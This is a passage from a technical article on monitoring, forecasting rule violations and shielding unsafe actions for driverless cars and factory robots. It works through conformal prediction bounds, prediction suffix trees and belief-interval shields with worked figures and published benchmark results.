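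If the confidence jumps from 0 to 0.9, the average passes 0.70 at the fifth frame, which takes a third of a second at the system's 15 frames a second. If the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0, the average drops below 0.45 after only two frames. For a bus's signals, an engineer would want the opposite behavior, with the car entering *Holding* at once and leaving it slowly.

On 490 video sequences, the system found 96.5% of work zones, but only 68.7% of the zones it reported were real. These figures count any overlap in time as a success, so they are a poor measure of timing. When Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues compared the times of state changes, only 43% of the true changes had a matching detected change within 30 frames, or two seconds at 15 frames a second. A monitor enforcing a rule such as "slow down within three seconds of entering" would therefore often start counting at the wrong moment.

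Deadlines have to allow for such errors. Take the requirement that a car stop within five seconds after a bus's signals come on. Suppose that the system recognises the signals up to 0.5 seconds late and the stop up to 0.1 seconds late. The interval it measures may then be up to 0.5 seconds shorter than the true one, or up to 0.1 seconds longer, so the monitor needs three verdicts:

| Measured interval | Verdict |
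|---|---|
| Up to 4.5 s | Satisfied |
| Between 4.5 s and 5.1 s | Undecided |
| More than 5.1 s | Violated |

The planner has to brake within the shorter limit of 4.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 7 metres before it reacts and another 31 metres while braking evenly over the remaining 4.5 seconds. The "short way ahead" in the formula for the bus rule therefore grows from 35 to 38 metres.

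False readings can hide a breach of the duty to stay stopped. If the network misses the signals for one frame while the car stands still, the automaton goes from *Holding* to *Clear* and back, and no harm results. The verdict changes only if the car sets off during that frame. But a planner that uses the same readings sets off in that frame, and the monitor misses the violation because it repeats the planner's error, as it would have repeated the remote worker's in Austin.

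Giving the monitor its own readings avoids this but can produce false alarms. If the planner waits for three "off" readings and the monitor waits for ten, the monitor will report a violation nearly every time the car sets off promptly after the signals end. Since *Violation* has no exit, one false alarm marks the whole drive as a violation. The monitor therefore has to allow movement for at least the difference between the two delays, here 0.7 seconds, before it reports a violation.

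## Forecasting violations before they happen

Even with perfect readings, a monitor reports a violation of the bus rule only once the car is moving. Until then its verdict is "undecided", which is no basis for braking. To prevent the violation, the car needs an estimate of how the trace will probably continue.

### The third verdict

A monitor reports "satisfied" if every continuation of the trace so far would satisfy the rule, "violated" if every continuation would violate it, and "undecided" otherwise. If the rule requires the car to stop within five seconds of a bus's signals coming on, the verdict changes to "satisfied" when the car stops. If the rule requires the car to stay stopped, the verdict remains "undecided" as long as the signals are on, because the car could still set off at the next step.

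The verdict depends on which continuations the monitor treats as possible. Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h, ten metres from a bus whose signals will stay on. Even braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 12 metres to stop, so it will pass the bus. A monitor that reads only true-or-false propositions still reports "undecided", because the formula allows the car to be standing still at the next step. A monitor with a model of braking could report the violation about 0.9 seconds before the car reaches the bus, but that is too late to prevent it. A useful warning has to come earlier, while both outcomes are still possible, so it has to be probabilistic.

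Researchers have forecast violations either by predicting the symbols that an automaton reads or by predicting trajectories and evaluating an STL formula on them.

### Prediction suffix trees

*Complex Event Forecasting with Prediction Suffix Trees* (Alevizos, Artikis and Paliouras, 2021) combines an automaton for a pattern with a Markov model learned from past streams. The automaton tracks how much of the pattern is complete, and the Markov model gives the probability of each next symbol.

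A model that uses the last seven symbols can be more accurate than one that uses only the latest, but it needs an entry for every possible sequence of seven. A prediction suffix tree keeps a longer history only where that changes the forecast. In an example with two symbols, a and b, an a is followed by another a with probability 0.7, but the probability drops to 0.1 if a b came before the first a. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.14, far from 1, so the learning algorithm adds the history "b, a" to the tree, provided that the next symbol is common enough after it. After a b, both symbols are equally likely whatever came earlier, so the tree stores no longer histories ending in b.

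Now suppose that the pattern is "a, then b" and that the last two symbols were both a. With that history, the next symbol is a with probability 0.75 and b with probability 0.25. Multiplying along each path gives the waiting time until the pattern is complete:

| Steps until completion | Next symbols | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | a, b | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 | 0.44 |
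| 3 | a, a, b | 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 4 | a, a, a, b | 0.75³ × 0.25 = 0.11 | 0.68 |

From this distribution, a program can compute the chance that the pattern will be complete within a given number of steps, or find the shortest window in which it will be completed with a chosen probability. For a probability of 50%, the window here is one to three steps. The method measures time in events, so a forecast in seconds requires either input at regular intervals or a second model of the time between events.

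Forecasting only the most likely input and running the ordinary automaton on it works poorly, because complex events are rare and the single most probable path seldom contains one. In the example, the most likely next symbol is always a, so the most likely future is an endless row of a's. The pattern never completes in that future, although it has a 68% chance of completing within four steps. Alevizos and colleagues tried this shortcut and found that it almost always failed to detect any future event.

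They tested the trees on a million simulated card payments, where the pattern was eight purchases of rising value, and on recorded ship movements around the French port of Brest. Longer histories improved the payment forecasts, but by less when more of the pattern had yet to occur. The researchers also gave the model a fact outside the pattern, whether the amount had risen by more than 100, because it distinguished fraud from ordinary spending. For the bus rule, the extra fact might be whether the cars alongside are moving off. But the trees processed about half as many events per second as the simpler Markov models.

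The ship task was to forecast whether a ship would soon enter the port. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. When the automaton was less than halfway to completion, every model had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing.

*Symbolic Register Automata for Complex Event Recognition and Forecasting* (2021) takes up forecasting for automata with registers.

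### EVENFLOW's factory robots

The European research project EVENFLOW applied event forecasting to robots that carry materials between factory workstations. It ran from October 2022 to September 2025, according to *EVENFLOW* from AIoDP, a European platform for AI research. AIoDP's *EVENFLOW Use Cases* (2023) reports that such robots perceive only part of a busy floor and sometimes stall or collide with people, objects or each other. Forecasts have to run on the robot's own computer, which has limited power, while sensor data arrive at a high rate.

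On the demonstration site for NeuroFlinkCEP, the event recognition system in Ntouni and colleagues' *Neurosymbolic Complex Event Recognition Optimized across IoT Platforms*, each record in the stream gives a robot's position and speed, and whether it is idle, deadlocked or touching something. A neural network converts the records into 22 symbols: one for a collision, one for stopping at an unknown place, ten for moving towards each of ten stations and ten for stopping at one of them. A Markov model that kept every history of three symbols would need 10,648 entries, and keeping every history of seven would take about 2.5 billion. A suffix tree would avoid most of these entries because a robot heading for station 4, for example, seldom stops at station 7.

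EVENFLOW uses neuro-symbolic learning for its forecasts. *Robust Learning and Reasoning for Complex Event Forecasting*, a page in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists NeSyA among the project's publications. NeSyA outputs a probability for each automaton state, which suits forecasting well. If the probabilities are 0.8 for one state and 0.2 for another, the forecast is the average of the two states' waiting-time distributions, weighted by those probabilities, so uncertainty about what the robot has perceived carries over into the forecast.

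The robot data came from simulation, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. The report describes forecasting from perceptual data as an advance on earlier techniques but gives no accuracy figures or count of collisions avoided. Such results would belong in the final evaluation of the robot case, which is among the project's public deliverables.

### Conformal bounds on a forecast margin

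Cars and robots move through continuous space, and a network can often forecast their positions more easily than their future symbols. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) joins the observed part of a trajectory to the forecast part, computes the margin by which the result satisfies or violates an STL formula, and uses conformal prediction to bound the error. The formula's time windows must be finite so that a forecast of limited length can determine whether it is satisfied.

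Their direct method applies the bound to the margin itself. For each calibration run, it computes

`R = forecast margin − true margin`

A positive R means that the forecast was too optimistic. With K calibration runs and a permitted failure probability δ, the usual conformal recipe takes the error in place (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the bound C. For a new run,

`P(true margin ≥ forecast margin − C) ≥ 1 − δ`

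Suppose a robot must stay at least two metres from a person. The forecast margin is 1.2 metres, and C is 0.8 metres for δ = 0.05. The true margin is therefore at least 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 metres with probability at least 95%, so the monitor certifies that the robot will keep the rule.

The indirect method bounds the position error at each future step and then computes the worst margin that these errors allow. All the bounds have to hold at once, so for a forecast of H steps each one gets a failure probability of only δ/H. Here is the same robot over three steps, with invented figures:

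| Steps ahead | Forecast distance | Forecast margin | Bound on position error | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 m | 1.9 m | 0.4 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 3.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.8 m | 0.7 m |
| 3 | 3.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.3 m | −0.1 m |

The smallest worst-case margin is −0.1 metres, so the indirect method does not certify a run that the direct method certified. However, it does show that the rule might be violated at the third step, so a planner can slow down or change course there. The position bounds also remain valid when an engineer changes the rule, as long as the forecast is long enough. The direct method needs a new C for each rule, though neither method requires retraining the network.

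The indirect method needs far more data than the direct method. Lindemann and colleagues tested both on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. Dividing the allowed failure probability of 0.05 across 200 steps leaves 0.00025 per step, and a finite bound at that level requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. They had 5,680, so the bound at each step was the largest error in the whole set. In the driving simulator CARLA, they used only the direct method because they had 200 calibration runs, enough for the indirect method to cover only ten steps.

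The CARLA car had to follow a long left turn. One controller imitated an expert, and the other used a control barrier function, a mathematical safety limit learned from expert driving. The first rule capped the car's distance from the lane centre at 2.25 metres after the first ten seconds. The second required that whenever the distance reached 1.25 metres, the car get closer than that within five seconds and stay closer for another five. The table gives counts out of 100 test runs for the direct method.

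| System and rule | Error within the bound C | No false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 100 |
| Imitation controller, 2.25 m limit | 95 | 99 |
| Barrier controller, 2.25 m limit | 95 | 100 |
| Imitation controller, return to centre | 98 | 99 |
| Barrier controller, return to centre | 92 | 98 |

The middle column should be around 95, and a result of 92 in 100 runs is within normal random variation. The last column counts a run as a success if it followed the rule or the monitor did not certify it. A monitor that certified nothing would score 100, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

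### Limits of the 95% guarantee

The 95% guarantee means that at most 5% of all runs may be certified by the monitor and then break the rule. It does not mean that a given certificate has a 95% chance of being correct. If the monitor certifies only one run in ten, half of its certificates could be wrong without exceeding the 5% limit.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the monitor ever gives a warning. Suppose 2% of bus stops end in a violation, and the network forecasts a comfortable margin every time. Its forecast is accurate for the other 98%, so C is small and the monitor certifies every stop. It misses every violation, but the guarantee still holds. The most-likely-future shortcut has the same weakness, and the error bound doesn't fix it when violations are rarer than δ.

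Lindemann and colleagues mention earlier work that used conformal prediction to limit the rate of missed alarms instead. One way is to calibrate only on runs that ended in a violation and set the threshold so that 95% of such runs would trigger an alarm. This needs at least 19 recorded violations, and many more to avoid an extremely cautious threshold, so most would have to come from a simulator.

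A predictive monitor can fail to certify a run as safe without forecasting a violation. If the forecast margin is 0.5 metres and the error may be 0.8 metres in either direction, the true margin could be anything from −0.3 to 1.3 metres. Only a forecast margin below −0.8 metres would justify the verdict "will probably violate". The monitor therefore also has an "undecided" verdict, and the engineer has to choose what the car does when the monitor returns it.

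Each guarantee applies to one moment fixed in advance, such as two seconds before the turn. A car that checks its forecast ten times a second during a 20-second stop makes 200 checks. Covering them all by dividing δ again would require 3,999 calibration runs, the same number as for the F-16. Hoxha and colleagues' monitor had the same problem when its guarantee had to cover a whole drive.

### Inferring where another robot is heading

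A network that outputs one path per road user forecasts poorly when that road user could go more than one way. If a robot ahead is equally likely to turn left or right, a network trained to minimise its average error may forecast a path down the middle. That forecast is wrong by a similar amount whichever way the robot turns, and the conformal bound has to be large enough to cover the error.

Intent inference keeps a probability for each destination. Lindemann and colleagues cite an earlier predictive monitor for mobile robots, a 2021 method by Yoon and Sankaranarayanan that combines Bayesian inference with intents written in logic. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose another robot is heading either for station A, which means crossing our robot's path, or for station B, which does not. The intents `F at_A` and `F at_B` each start with a probability of 0.5.

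The other robot then slows before the junction, which robots bound for A do 80% of the time and robots bound for B do 20% of the time. The probability of A becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Next it drifts left, which has probability 0.6 if it is bound for A and 0.3 if it is bound for B, so the probability of A rises to 0.48 / 0.54 ≈ 0.89. The monitor can now check its rule on a separate path for each intent, and it detects the likely crossing before the robot turns.

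The result depends on the list of intents. If the other robot is about to stall in the middle of the junction, neither formula describes what it will do, but the two probabilities still add up to 1. Engineers can add an intent such as "stops anywhere", but this spreads the forecast over more of the floor.

### Protection against shifted data

All these bounds assume that the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, but simulators differ from real streets, and traffic changes. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume instead that the two sources differ by at most a known amount ε. They extend a method for single systems that members of the group published in 2023.

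One allowed distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any event. If it rains in 5% of the calibration runs and 15% of real ones, the distance is at least 0.10. A bound that holds with probability 97% on the calibration source holds with probability at least 95% on any source within 0.02 of it. To guarantee 95% on those sources, the monitor therefore uses the 97% bound, which means taking a larger error from the sorted list.

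The next table shows the size of this drawback for 99 calibration runs and a 95% guarantee. The errors are invented, and the last column assumes that the forecast margins of safe passes are spread evenly between 0 and 4 metres.

| Permitted shift ε | Place in the list of errors | Bound C | Safe passes the monitor does not certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th | 0.8 m | 20% |
| 0.02 | 97th | 1.0 m | 25% |
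| 0.04 | 99th | 1.5 m | 38% |
| 0.05 | 100th (does not exist) | none | 100% |

If the car brakes whenever it has no certificate, the last column gives its false alarm rate. This rate rises steeply because the largest errors in the list are usually far apart. More data would not help in the last row, because once the permitted shift equals δ, the required position is always one past the end of the list. A guarantee of 95%, or even 90%, is therefore impossible in the rain example.

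Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often don't know ε in advance and have to choose a value for it. The guarantee then depends on the engineers' judgement of how much the street can differ from the simulator.

Their 2025 paper also covers groups of machines, using spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), which adds operators for a network of connected agents. A STREL formula can require, for example, that every drone in a swarm always be able to reach the base station through a chain of connected drones. The links depend on the drones' positions, so the monitor forecasts them all, derives the future links and bounds the error of the formula's margin. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a drone swarm simulator, with one drone that ignores the common plan as an example of a shift. The monitor is centralised and assumes a synchronised clock, which is feasible for a factory's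 own robots but not for all the traffic in a city.

### When a forecast changes the future

Suppose a monitor forecasts that a car will come too close to a pedestrian. The car brakes, the pedestrian sees this and crosses, and the violation never happens. The forecast may have been right about what would have happened without braking, but it looks like a false alarm in the recording. The pedestrian's path also differs from those in the calibration data, where the car didn't brake, so the error bound may no longer apply once the car brakes.

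One remedy is to record new calibration runs with the monitor connected to the brakes. But the new runs yield a different C. That changes when the car brakes, which changes the runs again. Engineers can avoid this loop by fixing the braking threshold before they measure the forecast errors under it. They have to repeat the measurement after any change to the threshold, the network or the planner. A change like Waymo's August 2025 prediction update would require a new measurement.

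Another remedy treats the effect of braking as a shift of at most ε, which is easy to bound if interventions are rare. A run without an intervention goes exactly as it would have gone without the monitor. If the monitor intervenes in 2% of approaches to a bus, at most 2% can turn out differently, however people react, so ε = 0.02 is enough. This argument fails in the table above, because a car that brakes whenever it lacks a certificate would brake in at least 20% of safe passes. The argument can work only if the car brakes on rarer evidence, such as a forecast of a probable violation. It also ignores slow changes in habits, since pedestrians who learn over the years that driverless cars always yield may step out more often in front of all of them, including cars that have not braked.

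A system can also make a separate forecast for each of the car's possible choices, as MakSafe does, so that the forecast for braking remains valid if the car brakes. But MakSafe assumes constant acceleration, so it does not account for other drivers' reactions. A learned model could forecast those reactions, but each choice would need calibration runs in which the car made it, and runs with emergency braking are scarce.

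Engineers can count false alarms by running the monitor in shadow mode, which records its warnings without acting on them, so the warnings don't affect what happens next. On a public road, however, a human driver has to be ready to intervene, and each intervention makes it hard to tell whether the predicted violation would have happened. Testing in a simulator puts no one at risk, but the simulated pedestrians react only as they were programmed or trained to.

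### Lead time and false alarms

Forecasts are less accurate further ahead, so a warning that comes early enough to be useful is more likely to be wrong. In the F-16 test, the bounds on altitude error grew as the forecast distance increased from 50 to 100 to 200 steps. The ship forecasts were no better than chance in the early stages of the pattern.

How early the warning has to come depends on how the car responds. At 50 km/h, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs the warning at least 0.9 seconds before it would reach the bus, plus its reaction time. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² takes 32 metres, which raises the 0.9 seconds to 2.3. Waiting for three consecutive forecasts to agree filters out momentary errors but, at ten forecasts per second, delays the warning by 0.2 seconds.

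Because violations are rare, most of the alarms raised by even an accurate monitor are false. Suppose one approach in 10,000 would end in a violation, and the monitor detects 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then raises about 100 false alarms for each real one. For this reason, Alevizos and colleagues report specificity, the share of negative cases that a model correctly leaves unflagged. Braking hard after each false alarm would itself be dangerous, since the driver behind may not expect it.

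The car can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in stages. An early, uncertain warning might only make it slow from 50 to 40 km/h, which shortens its emergency stopping distance from 12 to 8 metres and leaves time for a better forecast. It would brake hard only if the later forecast confirmed the first. False alarms matter much less when the car is already stopped behind a school bus, because each one only keeps it there for another second. Even a monitor that is wrong 99 times out of 100 would then delay the passengers very little.

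## Blocking unsafe actions when perception may be wrong

A forecast can only warn of a violation, but a shield prevents it by replacing any proposed action that could make the violation unavoidable. Engineers can prove that a car with such a shield never breaks its rule, but only if the shield receives the true state of the world. A camera network's estimate of that state is sometimes wrong.

### From automaton to shield

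Software first compiles the rule into an automaton. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses one that accepts exactly the "bad prefixes", the finite traces that break the rule however they continue. For the bus rule, these are the traces that reach *Violation*. The software then combines the automaton with a model of the car and its surroundings, so each combined state contains a physical situation and an automaton state.

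Suppose a car approaches a school bus with active signals. The model divides the road into cells, and the car's speed ranges from 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step, the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, changing its speed by at most 1, and then moves the number of cells given by its new speed. It breaks the rule if it moves more cells than are free between it and the bus, or if it moves again after stopping. The signals may stay on indefinitely.

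A state is lost if every action leads to a violation or to another lost state. A program finds the lost states by working backwards:

| Round | New lost states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed 2 with no free cells; speed 3 with 0 or 1 | Even braking takes the car past the bus |
| 2 | Speed 3 with 2 free cells | Braking leads to speed 2 with no free cells |
| 3 | None | The search ends |

The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows only actions that keep the system inside it. At speed 2 with three free cells, the car may brake or hold its speed. The shield blocks acceleration because it would put the car right behind the bus at speed 3, and the car would violate the rule one step later. Once the car has stopped, the automaton is in *Holding*, and the shield blocks every action that moves the car.

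*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes this calculation as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system responds. If the environment can always force a violation, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. The bus rule has this problem unless it includes an exception for cars that are too close to stop, because the signals can come on when the car is already level with the bus.

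Rodríguez and colleagues present a shield for rules that involve numbers. In one example, an input below 10 requires the next output to be above 9, and an input of 10 or more requires the current output not to exceed that input. If the last input was 5 and the current one is 10, the only legal whole number is 10. When the network proposes 11, the shield replaces it with 10. They also warn that a shield built around a single safe controller can override safe outputs merely because they differ from the controller's choice.

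### Adding a risk threshold

On a real road, almost every action carries some risk, so a shield that tolerates none may block everything. A probabilistic shield computes the risk of each action and compares it with a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the tool Tempest, which does this for Markov decision processes:

`risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)`

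Here V(s′) is the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from the next state s′. The risk of an action is therefore calculated assuming that the car behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose that the road in the bus example is wet and that braking fails to reduce the car's speed in 2% of steps. At speed 2 with three free cells, the risks are

| Action | Risk |
|---|---|
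| Brake | 0.08% |
| Hold speed | 4.0% |
| Accelerate | 100% |

With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows the car to brake or hold its speed, but at 1% it allows only braking. Tempest can also treat other road users as opponents who always make the worst move for the car, which removes the need to estimate how likely each move is.

The total risk of a drive can exceed the threshold applied to each action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give a model with three steps. In each of the first two, the agent chooses between an action that fails with probability 0.1 and one with no immediate risk. The third step fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. With a threshold of 0.2, the risky action passes at both of the first two steps, because its risk, including the third step, is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. An agent that takes both risky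 actions fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. A classical shield, which tolerates no risk, guarantees safety and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. With a permitted risk between 0 and 1, these two properties can conflict. Suppose a robot enters the left or the right corridor with equal probability, each corridor offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the corridors meets the limit, whichever corridor it is. But a shield that allows both such policies must also allow one that takes the fatal action in both corridors and therefore always fails, because the shield observes only one corridor in each run.

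A shield can avoid the conflict if the agent declares its plans in advance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent a "violation budget", which it must divide among the possible next states before it knows which one will occur. In the corridor example, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, an average of 0.5, but it cannot assign 1 to both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, on their model and under mild assumptions, the shield admits all safe policies and no others. The method also works when engineers have to estimate the model's probabilities from data, because it can use a range for each probability and guard against the worst values.

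### When the state is an estimate

All these shields look up the current state. If the car is at speed 2 with one free cell but perception reports three, the classical shield lets the car hold its speed, so it passes the bus. If perception misses the signals, the automaton goes to *Clear* and the shield no longer enforces the rule.

Researchers often study this problem on TaxiNet, a benchmark in which a camera guides an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle, and a controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The usual model divides the distance into five ranges and the angle into three. With one failure state, this makes 16 states.

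TaxiNet suits this research because the model is small enough for exact calculation, and its errors come from a real network that processes images. Several groups have used it, and published error counts let them test new methods on the same data. Keeping to a centreline also resembles keeping to a lane. However, the rule is only an invariant, and adding the four-state bus automaton would multiply the number of combined states by up to four.

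### The conformal shield

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single estimate of the state with a conformal prediction set, which contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if an ordinary shield would allow it in every state in the set. If the aircraft could be at the centre or at the left edge, the shield blocks a left turn, although the turn would be safe from the centre.

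They also prove a bound on total risk. If every permitted action has a risk of at most λ, the probability of failing within n steps is at most

`1 − (1 − λ)^n`

Each permitted action leads directly to failure with probability at most λ, so the agent survives each step with probability at least 1 − λ. For λ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the probability of failure is therefore at most 9.5%. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, values from the experiments, the bound is 96%, which is almost no guarantee.

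However, the proof covers only a shield that has perfect perception and always allows at least one action. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for the conformal shield to future work, so the experiments are the only evidence for it so far.

For these experiments, they simulated a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft and collected 5,500 camera images, 15% of them for calibration. A model checker computed the robot's probabilities of failing, getting stuck with no allowed action, and completing runs of up to 30 steps. Raising the conformal confidence from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made failures rarer but the sets larger, and the robot got stuck much more often. At 95%, the robot seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's single best estimate, but at the higher levels it completed fewer runs than with that shield.

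### The shield changes its own calibration

The conformal guarantee of 95% is an average over cases like those in the calibration data, but a shield changes which states the robot visits. Suppose the sets contain the true state in 98% of images from the centre of the taxiway and 68% of those from the edges. If 90% of the calibration images come from the centre, the average is 95%. If the robot spends half its time near the edges, the average falls to 83%. A shield that keeps the robot near the centre would raise the average, but engineers cannot assume this.

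Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest collecting new images with the shield in operation, recalibrating and repeating. They have not shown that this loop converges. The same loop arises when a forecast triggers braking.

### The interval POMDP shield

A year later, two of the same researchers, Scarbro and Mangal (2026), proposed another solution in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They measure perception errors separately for each true state. The probability that the network outputs "left edge" when the aircraft is at the centre does not depend on how often the aircraft is there, so it stays the same when the aircraft's route changes.

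A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the controller receives only perception outputs, not the state itself. An interval POMDP gives each output probability a lower and an upper limit, because engineers estimate it from a limited number of labelled images. For example, if a particular error never occurs in 100 images, a 95% confidence interval still allows it a probability of up to 3.6%. TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 outputs, which gives 256 intervals. For all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence, the upper limit for that error has to rise to 8.8%.

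The shield uses these intervals to update a whole range of beliefs. Suppose there are two states that do not change, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. Perception now produces an output that occurs with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 combines the least favourable values:

`0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538`

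The highest combines the most favourable:

`0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871`

If an action is safe only in state 1 and the threshold β is 0.6, the shield blocks the action because the lower limit, 0.538, is below β. A shield that used the midpoints of all the ranges would compute 0.727 and allow it. A second output of the same kind raises the lower limit to 0.671, so the interval shield also allows the action.

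With more states, the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to track because its number of corners can grow exponentially over time. Scarbro and Mangal instead use linear programming to compute only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. The resulting envelope contains every possible belief and some impossible ones, so the shield may block a safe action but never allows one that falls below the threshold.

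### How strong the guarantee is

Let γ be the lowest probability with which an action that is allowed in the true state keeps the system among the safe states. Scarbro and Mangal prove that the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

`(βγ)^H`

provided that the true output probabilities lie within their intervals and the shield always has an action to allow. In all four of their benchmarks, γ is 1. The bound is then

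| β | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

At ten decisions a second, a 20-second stop behind a school bus takes 200 steps. Even β = 0.999 guarantees only an 82% chance of avoiding failure during that stop, and the shield would have to be 99.9% certain of each action in the worst case. The bound is pessimistic because an action that the ordinary shield would have blocked does not always cause a failure. On TaxiNet with β = 0.95, the bound is 36% over 20 steps, while 66% of the test runs avoided failure.

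The model also assumes that the probability of an error depends only on the current state. When low sun causes a run of misreadings, the chance of another error after the first is far above the upper limit of the model's interval. The second output in the two-state example would then add almost no information, but the shield would treat it as independent evidence and allow the action.

The intervals also offer little protection in new conditions, such as snow. They account only for the small size of the sample, so they shrink as engineers add data.

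### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on the same trained controllers. One uses only the latest perception output. The single-belief shield keeps one ordinary belief, calculated from point estimates. The envelope shield is the method described above. The sampling shield approximates it by tracking up to 500 sampled beliefs, which is faster but may miss the worst case and has no guarantee. The fifth, a support-based shield that Carr and colleagues published in 2023, tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are.

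Besides TaxiNet, the benchmarks are Obstacle, a grid in which 50 states produce only three different outputs; CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole; and Refuel, a grid in which the agent must avoid obstacles and running out of fuel. Each cell gives the percentages of 200 runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, at the threshold with the fewest failures:

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
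|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | too slow | too slow |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | too many state sets |

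None of the shields makes TaxiNet acceptably safe. The shields with the lowest failure rates there stop nearly every run, and even the envelope shield fails in a quarter of runs that last only 20 steps. The support-based shield gets stuck because it treats a state with probability 0.0001 like one with probability 0.49, so it can block an action because of a very unlikely state. On CartPole, where each output nearly identifies the state, the choice of shield makes little difference.

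The envelope shield's advantage over the single-belief shield is also uncertain. When Scarbro and Mangal instead chose thresholds to maximize safe runs, the single-belief shield finished 63% of TaxiNet runs safely and the envelope shield 53%, but the single-belief shield also failed more often (36% against 25.5%). In another TaxiNet test with unfavourable perception errors, the envelope shield failed in 27% of runs and the single-belief shield in 29.5%, a difference well within the random variation of 200 runs. The single-belief shield finished 70% of those runs safely, and the envelope shield 53.5%.

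They also compared the new shields with the conformal shield, using the simulated taxiway images from 2025. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The envelope shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The distribution of states was the same in calibration and use, so this test does not show whether the interval method handles a change in that distribution, which is the problem that motivated it.

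The envelope is fast enough only for small models. On TaxiNet, which has 16 states, it took 83 milliseconds on average to make a decision, compared with 21 for sampling and less than 0.01 for the single belief. That is just fast enough for a car that decides ten times a second, but a useful model of a street has far more than 16 states. Even sampling took 384 milliseconds on Refuel, which has 344 states.

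### When no action is allowed

With perfect perception, a classical shield that starts inside the winning region never runs out of safe actions, because every state there has at least one action that keeps the system inside. This guarantee no longer holds when perception is uncertain. If an aircraft may be at the left edge heading left or at the right edge heading right, each state has a safe action, but no single action is safe in both.

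When no action meets the threshold, Tempest falls back on the least risky one or on a fixed action, such as braking, that the engineer has chosen. Scarbro and colleagues mention other options, which are taking another reading, halting or alerting a human operator. Another reading helps little if glare causes the errors in both readings, and the operator may also be wrong, as the remote worker in Austin was.

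Getting stuck does little harm behind a school bus, where the car can stay stopped, but stopping in a freeway lane may be more dangerous than the action the shield blocked. The model must therefore include a fallback manoeuvre, such as pulling over, and the shield must keep it available at every step. If the car reaches the end of the hard shoulder before the shield runs out of allowed actions, it is too late to pull over. TaxiNet has no such manoeuvre because the aircraft moves forward whichever action it chooses, so its stuck rates are hard to translate into consequences for a car.

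None of the guarantees above covers a fallback action that fails the shield's test. A system that gets stuck in a fifth of its runs therefore operates without a guarantee for part of the time, likely including its most dangerous moments.

### Shielding longer manoeuvres

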